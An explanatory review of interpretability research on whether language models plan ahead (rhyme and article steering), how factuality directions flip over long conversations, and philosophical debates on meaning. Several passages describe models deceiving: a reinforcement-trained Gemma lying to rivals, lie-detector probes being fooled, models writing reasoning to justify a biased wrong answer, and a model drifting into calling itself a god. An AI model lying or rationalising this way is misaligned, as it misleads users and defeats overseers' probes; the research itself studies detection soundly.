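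Length predictions have a similar weakness. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, probes the activation at the first generated token and treats a high correlation with the final length as a sign that the model has already planned how much to write. But if the user asked for 200 words, the activation may only encode that request.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the reply, to predict the story animals and whether an answer would be correct. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that a model first represents an outline of the reply, then mainly the next few words, and then the overall result again as the reply nears it. The dip may also have occurred because the probes were trained on activations at the end of the prompt and fitted those in mid-reply less well, even if the information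 was still there. The later rise is less surprising, because by then the text contains more evidence of the outcome.

Dong and colleagues asked the chat models to state the length of an answer in tokens before giving it, and the estimates were far less accurate than the probes' predictions. For base models, the correlation between estimated and real length was close to zero. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because they made each estimate in a separate run, with a different prompt from the one that produced the measured reply. Still, the size of the gap suggests that a model can contain information about its coming reply without being able to report it.

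### Why predictability is not planning

Hanna and Ameisen object to calling any of this planning. A model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it only has to add two each time. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

They tested the objection on one of Dong and colleagues' tasks. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked several models to add a sentence introducing an animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. For Llama-3-8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, which is similar to the original result.

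Next, they paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal. They copied the second prompt's last-token activations at every layer into the run on the first prompt. If the information the probe had read determined the animal, the reply should now have contained the second prompt's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model, and the animal usually didn't change.

The models may still have had a plan somewhere. Only the last token had changed, so they could attend to the original story at earlier positions, and Hanna and Ameisen accept that altering a plan carried by several features would require changing all of them. But what the probe found at the last token evidently had little influence on the choice of animal. The wording did not seem to prepare for that choice either. One reply said that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", and "small, curious"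 could describe almost any animal in a children's story.

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), models generated a series of random samples, and their activations at the comma after each sample predicted later ones. The predictions were drastically worse for samples further ahead, but they improved as the series grew. Eventually the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in later tokens for a Llama model and close to 100% for a Qwen model. The paper describes this as the model settling into a plan, but it may only mean that the series had become easier to continue, like a series that goes up in twos.

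There is also a limit on how specific a plan can be before the reply starts. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model has to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". When the user asks for the number, the model gives one, for example 7. The text up to "DONE" is identical in every run, and so are the activations. If one run ends in 7 and another in 3, the difference must have arisen when the program randomly picked the final token. The model may have favoured 7 from the start, but it can't have already chosen 7 in one run and 3 in the other.

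The same applies to an ordinary question. Before the first word of the reply, the activations can represent what a typical reply would contain, or which replies are likely, but not which one the user will get. Dong and colleagues avoided this by having the models always output the most probable token, so each prompt had only one reply.

### The rabbit couplet

Rhyme makes it possible to test for backward planning, because a poet who waits until the last word to think of a rhyme may find that none fits. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued:

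> His hunger was like a starving rabbit

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a cross-layer transcoder to study how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features made the model end the line with other rhymes much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Injecting the word "green" at the same point made the model end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

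The "habit" version meets both conditions. The last word changed, which counts as forward planning, and the words before it changed from a comparison that suits an animal to a phrase that suits a habit. However, the result rests on a few striking examples from a model whose weights are private, and Maar and colleagues point out that outside researchers can't reproduce it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and turn the description back into an activation. At the line break, the description included "rabbit" as the likely ending. They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation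 at that one token.

The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as endings. Some lines were odd, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, the same method reliably produced "mouse" at the layer Lindsey and colleagues had identified. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have intervened at the wrong layer in Opus 4.6, or that its plan may be spread over several tokens. The experiment is good evidence of forward planning but weaker evidence of backward planning, because "like a ferocious" would have suited a rabbit almost as well.

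A J-lens swap changed the wording more clearly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and Sonnet 4.5 answered with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning", which suits "light", so the planned rhyme had affected it. This is a single couplet, and because the researchers made the swap at every position, the result doesn't show that the state at the start of the line was responsible. Nanda's team couldn't reproduce the poetry results on Qwen3.6-27B.

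### Rhymes and articles in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues set out to measure planning on a larger scale with a simpler method. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of ten rhymes, such as "-ight" or "-ake", they had Claude write 105 first lines. They then computed a steering vector for changing one rhyme into another:

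s = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

They added s at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, at whichever layer worked best. Steering at one token is enough to test forward planning. In nearly all the models, steered couplets ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered couplets ended in the correct one.

To test backward planning, the researchers checked whether the middle of the second line made the rhyme more likely. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the second was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". Without the first line, the model has no cue to rhyme with "brick". If it still produces a word ending in "-ick" more often than it does after lines written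 for other rhymes, the wording of the second line must favour that rhyme.

All 23 models passed this test. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. With Gemma 2 9B, for example, a line that began "Soaring above" and ended "where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In that model, Maar and colleagues also found two attention heads that carry much of the effect of steering. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influence word choice only towards the end of the second line. In four couplets, setting only these heads to the values they had under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations, such as "every trick" and "sun and rain".

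Maar and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to conversation. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions with those answers. Steering toward the other noun near the end of the question made that noun more common in the answers, and in all 23 models it shifted the balance between "a" and "an" toward that noun's article. When the question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other much less often than a question about the other noun would have. They think the plan for an answer is probably spread over several positions and layers.

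If steering changes the article, the vector may only have promoted "a" or "an" directly, with the noun adapting afterwards. A small experiment with Gemma 3 27B addresses this. The question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". The model normally continued with "are 3". When steered towards an answer of 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" instead of steering the model, it never wrote "1". The steering had therefore changed the number as well as the verb. This prompt was one of the most successful, and steering often failed to change the number in others.

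### Planning in the Qwen-3 family

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoder features. In one task, the models had to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the next word should be "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", which is the more common article. The middle-sized models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

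In that model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. When the researchers switched off such features, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, the probability rose. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", perhaps because a model produces "a" by default, without a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features might simply overlap with the output vector for "an" by boosting them again while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so the "accountant" features worked largely by activating other features, including some that promote a particular article.

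A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would make the article part of the answer. This explanation is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the verb depends on the number after it, and the larger models got those sentences right too. Smaller models could do the subtraction but wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had not planned the number before writing the verb.

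With the couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time but seemed to do little planning of the second line's ending before starting it. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active. They caused the model to attend back to the first line and copy its rhyme features, such as one for "-ayed", which then promoted a rhyming word.

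To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers compared two versions of the second line, one the model had written normally and one it had written under steering, both without the last word. They kept the first line, continued to steer towards the new rhyme, and had the model complete each version. If the steered wording had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the steered version. It produced the rhyme about equally often with both.

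### How both results can hold

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 from four families, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Five from Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion |
| What the steering changed | The average difference between lines with two rhymes | Features selected for representing sounds |
| First line during the test | Deleted | Kept |
| Steering during the test | Absent, because the steered token is gone | Still on |
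| Comparison | Wording written for this rhyme and for other rhymes | Steered and original wording |
| Result | The wording favours the rhyme in every model | The steered wording is no better than the original |

The studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Hanna and Ameisen's larger models, steering also changed words in the middle of the line, earlier than random sampling usually would. The studies disagree about whether the new words help the new rhyme.

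Maar and colleagues' test can detect slight help from the wording, because the wording is the only clue the model has left. A single word near the end of the line, such as "golden" before "light", could be enough for the model to pass. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model also has the first line and the steering. Suppose the steering works in 40 couplets out of 100, and in those the model can find a rhyme after almost any wording. Both versions of the line would then succeed about 40 times, even if one set up the rhyme slightly better. So the first test could detect a weak form of backward planning that the second would miss.

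The subject of the poem may also account for some of the difference. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, and a second line on that subject will tend to lead to "light" or "bright" whether or not the model has planned a rhyme. An average difference between two sets of lines could therefore reflect their subjects as well as their sounds. This should affect Hanna and Ameisen's features less, because they chose ones that respond to short word fragments with the same sound.

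Even Hanna and Ameisen found some preparation a word or two ahead. In a few couplets, features promoted a specific word before its turn, such as "night" in "in the night". When they strengthened the "night" feature in an unrelated story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". A feature for "dream" led to phrases such as "recurring dream". These cases were rare, but more common in larger models. Maar and colleagues' results also suggest that planning a specific word is harder than planning a rhyme. When they steered between "light" and "night", which rhyme, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

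It is also debatable whether a state at the end of the first line is a plan. The activation at "brick" has to represent the word, including its sound. If a researcher changes that sound to "-ain", the model may rhyme with "-ain" only because it attends to that word when it generates the rhyme. The line break is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound of its own.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions, the last word and the line break, in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma 3 27B but had almost no effect in the other models, where the same replacement at the last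 word worked well.

In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. When Ma and Rui changed only the information these heads carried from the last word, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time, almost as often as when they replaced the whole activation. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

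A probe could also read the rhyme at the line break in the other models, but those models used the last word instead. This counts as forward planning only under a broad definition, since the models may just be storing what they have to rhyme with. Gemma 3 27B and the Claude models seem to come closer to preparing a rhyme in advance. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B.

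### Plans for a whole answer

Almost all the causal evidence concerns a single word, number or rhyme that the model usually produces within one line of text. Exact words seem hard to anticipate in ordinary prose. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on general text, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. But a chat model could plan the conclusion or tone of its answer without planning the words.

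Some evidence suggests that a model plans its reply before writing it. In addition to Dong and colleagues' predictions of six properties, Pochinkov (2025) decoded the topic of a model's next paragraph from its activations just before the paragraph began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five conversations in which an early version of Opus 4.6 unexpectedly switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In all five, the descriptions of its activations mentioned the new language well before the model used it. These findings concern whole paragraphs or replies, but they show only that the information is present early. Dong and colleagues leave open whether it influences what the model writes.

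Maar and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence from Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards a wrong answer and found that the models often wrote out reasoning to justify it. The models had apparently settled on the answer before writing the reasoning, which would be backward planning over several sentences. However, something in the prompt had pushed them towards that answer, so these cases don't show that a model would form such a plan for an ordinary question.

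A direct test would change the state that represents a conclusion, such as whether to recommend an operation, at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The researcher would then check whether the arguments in the reply change to support the new conclusion before the model states it. To rule out the possibility that the change only made certain words more likely, the researcher would delete the final recommendation and check whether another reader reaches the new conclusion from the arguments alone, as in the test with the deleted rhyme.

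Finding the state to change is the hard part, because a recommendation has no single word like "rabbit" to trace back from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a direction that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, and tracing which earlier features contribute to it.

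## Checking that a reading holds as the conversation goes on

Most of the directions described so far came from single questions or short passages, but people talk to chat models for dozens of turns, and a direction's meaning may change over a conversation that long. This may be why Neplenbroek and colleagues' age probe got less accurate over six rounds of conversation with OLMo.

To check whether a reading holds, a researcher can fit a direction on questions with no conversation before them, then replay a conversation and test the direction again at each turn. Using some questions about the conversation's subject and some about other subjects helps show why a direction fails. If a direction for "true" fails on physics questions after a chat about cooking, the activations have probably changed generally. If it fails only on cooking questions, the change is related to the subject of the conversation.

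### The margin score

Lampinen, Li and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They had a language model write yes/no questions and reword each one so that the opposite answer became correct, which stops a classifier from succeeding by detecting the word "yes". They then gave Gemma each question with each answer separately and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token, which shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't have given. To find the direction for "factual", they trained a linear classifier on general questions, mostly about basic science.

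If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q, before conversion to a probability, then

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

where aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question i and aᵢ⁻ is the other one. A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the order has reversed. The table works this out with invented scores for two questions. The factual answer to both is "No", at least as the researchers label them. (Qualia are subjective experiences, such as what it is like to see red.)

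| Question | When | φ for "No" | φ for "Yes" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | Before the conversation | 2.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 − (−1.5) = 3.5 |
| Do you experience qualia? | After it | −1.8 | 0.6 | −1.8 − 0.6 = −2.4 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Before | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5.0 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | After | 1.9 | −2.3 | 4.2 |

The margin for the qualia question has changed sign. Adding the margins for the two questions would have hidden this, because the total would have fallen from 8.5 to 1.8 and stayed positive. The margin also doesn't reflect changes that affect both answers equally. If the conversation had lowered both qualia scores by 3, the margin would still be 3.5, but the classifier would now label both answers non-factual. Lampinen and colleagues saw some general lowering of this kind in one conversation, so the separate scores are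 worth checking too.

### Opposite day

As a warm-up, they told Gemma that it was opposite day and to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. The scripted reply plays along by denying that it is opposite day. Two sample exchanges follow, and in one the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. The factual and non-factual answers to new science questions were much less separated after the first exchange, and by the end they had swapped sides. A direction for "ethical" flipped in the same way.

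The classifier had probably found something like "the answer expected here", since three exchanges are unlikely to have changed what the model represents about astronomy. In an ordinary context the expected answer is also the factual one, so the training data couldn't separate the two.

The researchers therefore fitted a stricter direction. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data but still labelled the answers by the facts. For example, "No, sound can't travel through a vacuum" is labelled factual in both contexts, even though it is the wrong answer on opposite day. The classifier can be correct in both contexts only if its output doesn't depend on whether an answer follows the opposite-day instruction. The researchers used this direction from then on.

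### What flipped and what held

The researchers replayed two conversations. One was part of a published exchange with another chat model about whether that model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras (centres of energy in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ended up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for general facts stayed positive, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative.

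The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage that were factually correct.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | Not tested |
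| Chakras | 77.8 | Not tested | Not tested | 0 |

The researchers chose the layer partly for how well it separated general facts after the conversations, so the stability of those facts is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. But the contrast between general and topical questions also appeared in the other layers where factuality was readable.

Gemma had written neither conversation. When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the margin flipped in much the same way. A pre-written script is therefore a reasonable substitute for a live conversation, and researchers can replay it to several models.

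They also replayed an LLM-written debate in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In another test, they added a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. The chakras margin then moved much of the way back towards the correct answers.

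Stories had a much weaker effect. After Gemma had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representations of the relevant questions barely changed. A story about a conscious language model called Gemma changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. So the subject matter can't be the whole cause. But each story was one long reply instead of many exchanges, so the fictional framing may not account for all of the difference.

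These results come from a handful of conversations and mostly from one model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed hardly any. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so it gave no useful baseline for later measurements.

### Did the model's estimate of the truth change?

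The most literal explanation of the flips is that the conversation changed the model's estimate of what is true. The stricter direction gives this some support because it passed a test that the original direction failed. The debate is strong evidence against this explanation. An estimate of the truth shouldn't reverse whenever the other speaker takes a turn, and one critical exchange shouldn't undo most of the effect of a long conversation.

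Both results fit better with the idea that the direction follows what the model's current role would say, which is the explanation Lampinen and colleagues favour. This would also explain why general facts kept their sign, since a spiritual guide who believes in chakras still thinks that sound can't travel through a vacuum.

Perhaps the direction never represented truth. This overlaps with the role explanation, since a direction that matches the role's answers was mislabelled from the start. We do not yet know whether some other direction in the same activations still separates true answers from false ones after the flip.

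In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model learns a secret value of 0 or 1 and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning, lied to rivals every time. A probe for the secret value, trained only on conversations with allies, scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, where 0.5 is chance, so it ranked the two values almost exactly backwards. With allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the training data could not determine which of them the probe would follow. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

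The truth was still perfectly readable, although the near-zero score could have been taken as evidence that the model had stopped representing it. But the game is an easy case because the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. The second probe also had about twice as much training data.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used more natural falsehoods. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, then placed both the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer after the same character instructions. On Gemma 3 27B, one earlier honesty probe scored 0.982 when only the false answers followed the character instructions, because the instructions gave the label away. It fell to 0.201 when both kinds of answer followed them.

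Some of these failures came from probes that detected compliance instead of truth. In one test, the instructions require square brackets and the question is 7 + 6. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instructions, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows them. Almost all the earlier probes tended to score answers like "[11]" as more truthful. The same confusion could affect readings of the chakras conversation, because an answer in character also goes along with the user.

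The researchers' own probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B with both answers after the character instructions. Its training data included questions where the instructions called for the wrong answer, which is close to what Lampinen and colleagues did with opposite day on the same model. It is therefore a little surprising that the probe's direction mostly kept working under role-play while theirs flipped. The characters came from a one-line instruction before a single question, which may be a weaker influence than a long conversation. The probe also read the token that ends the reply, not the word "Yes" or "No". Applying it to the replayed chakras conversation would be a good way to find out whether the truth is still readable there.

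### Roles and personas

Other work suggests that playing a role needn't overwrite the model's representation of the facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored false statements that the person would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether", on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training the model to play the person raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. By contrast, training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

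The roles did have some effect, because falsehoods that the person would have believed held up better than those they would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues still conclude that role-play mostly changes what a model says. This seems to conflict with the flips in Gemma, although a role set by instructions or training may work differently from one that develops over many turns.

A model can also represent a belief and the facts at the same time. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found one small set of directions that controls the colour in the answer, and others, active where the question is asked, that select between Anna's belief and reality. Changing the selecting directions switched the answer between blue and red without bringing in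 a colour from another text. Nobody seems to have tested whether something similar happens when the model itself plays a believer. If it does, the conversation may change which answer the model selects while leaving the other available.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured the role directly. They had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations over each character's replies. Their axis is

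v = average activation as the ordinary assistant − average activation across the characters

The strength of v in a reply measures how close the model is to its usual role. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to take on another identity. When asked to be an economist, Qwen 3 32B claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The consciousness conversation that flipped Gemma's margin is of this last kind. The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply well (53% to 77% of the variance), but poorly predicted how far that reply would move from the previous one. The role therefore depends more on what the user has just written than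 on where the model was a turn earlier, which fits the rapid swings in the debate. Lu and colleagues didn't measure factuality, so their results don't show that drift along the axis causes it to flip. A researcher could measure both drift and factuality in the same replay.

### How evidence builds up in a conversation

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the role as something the model infers. Each earlier reply in character is evidence that the model is playing that character, and steering changes how likely the character was to begin with. If p is the probability of an answer in character, N the number of earlier examples and m the strength of steering, then

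log(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* reflects the starting probability, *a* reflects the effect of steering, and γ and α reflect how quickly evidence builds up. The formula was fitted to Llama-3.1-8B's answers after up to 128 examples of personas such as a narcissist. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the real probabilities.

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the same steering, worth a·m = 1, has very different effects:

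| Earlier examples | Without steering | With steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 16 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 64 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

Steering that has almost no effect at the start of a conversation can change the model's behaviour a few turns later and then stop making a difference. The formula also predicts that the behaviour changes fairly suddenly, in this case at 16 examples without steering and 9 with it. Real conversations are less consistent than these experiments, in which every example supported the same behaviour.

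### When steering reverses

Lampinen and colleagues found a reversal, which the formula can't explain because *a* stays the same throughout. They fitted a new direction at the token before the answer and used it to push Gemma towards "Yes". This worked on the chakras questions with no conversation, but after the chakras conversation the same push made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects before and after the conversation, so a direction that keeps working through one long conversation may fail in another.

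One possible cause is that the relevant direction rotates as the conversation goes on. If the direction that now promotes "Yes" is at an angle θ to the original, a push of strength α along the original contributes α cos θ along the new one. At 60 degrees half the push remains, at 90 degrees none does, and at larger angles it pushes against "Yes".

Context rotates such directions. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle between a model's true–false directions for a statement with and without a passage of context. In four models, the two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and much closer in the middle ones, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training caused larger rotations than passages that agreed with it. An earlier study, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), found that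 even irrelevant text had a sizeable effect on where sentences fell along such directions.

Steering can also go wrong because the model's steered replies become part of the conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tuned several methods on the first reply of Qwen3-8B, then applied them for 20 turns. One common method adds the average difference between two sets of activations. With it, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck repeating itself. With the paper's own method, the share fell only from 93% to 80%.

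Lu and colleagues avoid a constant push by setting a minimum strength τ for the assistant direction. For a direction v of length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 2, an activation with a strength of 3 stays unchanged, while one with a strength of 0.5 is increased by 1.5. With suitable settings, this method cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on the benchmarks tested. The size of the correction depends on how far the model has drifted, but the method still relies on v having the same meaning throughout the conversation.

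### Validating a reading in a long dialogue

Refitting the probe at every turn can introduce variation of its own. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive a rival, using 14 different wordings. Probes refitted on the ally conversations for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival conversations, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent variation came from the refitting. A frozen probe is better for tracking change, while a refitted one is useful for checking whether the information is still there.

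A researcher who wants to rely on a reading in a long conversation could work through these checks:

1. **Separate the labels.** Include training examples where the true answer differs from the expected, obedient or in-character one.
2. **Freeze the direction,** then score both possible answers at several turns.
3. **Keep topical and unrelated questions apart,** and confirm that the model can answer both sets before the conversation starts.
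4. **Vary the role.** Replay the conversation with the model on the other side, with a correction at the end, and as an explicit story.
5. **Record what the model does.** *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the opinions a model states from the actions it chooses, and either can change as context builds up.
6. **If the reading flips, look for the information elsewhere.** Train a second probe on labelled examples from late in other conversations, and test it on conversations it hasn't seen.
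7. **Repeat any steering test at the turn where the steering will be used,** and check the direction of the effect as well as its size.

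## What the findings say about where meaning resides

Suppose a direction for France passes all these checks. It follows the country across wordings and languages, the model relies on it, and it keeps working late in a conversation. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether the meaning of "France" is in that direction, mostly because they disagree about what makes anything mean something, rather than because they doubt the experiments.

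In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping Claude Sonnet 4.5's direction for France with its direction for China changed the model's answer about the capital from "Paris" to "Beijing", although the text still read "France".

### Form without meaning

According to Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a system that learns only from text has no way to learn meaning. ("NLU" is natural language understanding.) They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

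M ⊆ E × I

Meaning can be defined as the set of pairs that match expressions with what people intend to communicate by them. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. A model trained only to predict text gets a great many expressions but no intents, so it has nothing from which to learn the pairs.

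"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" (2020) illustrates its argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

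The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. A may find the answer meaningful, but only because A does all the interpreting. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a stick or a bear is. Bender and Koller tried the question on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

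As part of their argument, Bender and Koller predict that the octopus's messages will sooner or later differ from those of someone who knows what the words refer to. Current chat models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so that example no longer supports the prediction. But the argument covers only systems that learn solely by predicting text. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from data with extra information about intent, and that even the tests programmers write for their code, which pair inputs with outputs, provide a little of this information. Chat models now also learn from human ratings and automatic checks, and many learn from images. Their success therefore doesn't refute the argument, though the argument may no longer apply to any chat model that people use.

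The rest of the argument depends on the definition. Bender and Koller consider a hypothetical model that learns from separate texts in two languages, with no translations, and translates as well as an ordinary system. They say that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that the conclusion might instead imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Because they can respond this way, good performance on a language task is only weak evidence against their conclusion.

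Bender and Koller also discuss internal representations. These capture which words have similar meanings, but Bender and Koller call that a weak reflection of meaning because nothing connects the representations to the things the words are about. They would presumably say that the swap from France to China shows how the model organises words, and that "Beijing" becomes an answer about a city only when a reader understands it.

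Another of their thought experiments suggests what could count against their view. A model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They consider this task impossible, so a model that could do it would be strong evidence that form contains more than they allow. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a step in that direction. Researchers compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images, and found that a linear mapping could convert one kind of representation to the other quite precisely. The match was better for larger models. However, the researchers had to learn the mapping, and neither kind of model contained it.

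*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey, conducted before the current generation of chat models, in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the meaning of a concept consists largely of its relations to other concepts, a view known as conceptual role theory. They reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. Nobody can point to justice or wit, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. A postage stamp is usually a piece of paper, but it could be a piece of glass, a barcode or, in a society of intelligent ants, a pheromone. It would still be a stamp because of how it relates to letters, payment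 and delivery.

A model can learn such relations from text because people who had the concepts wrote the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, so it lacks part of the concept, but it may have other parts.

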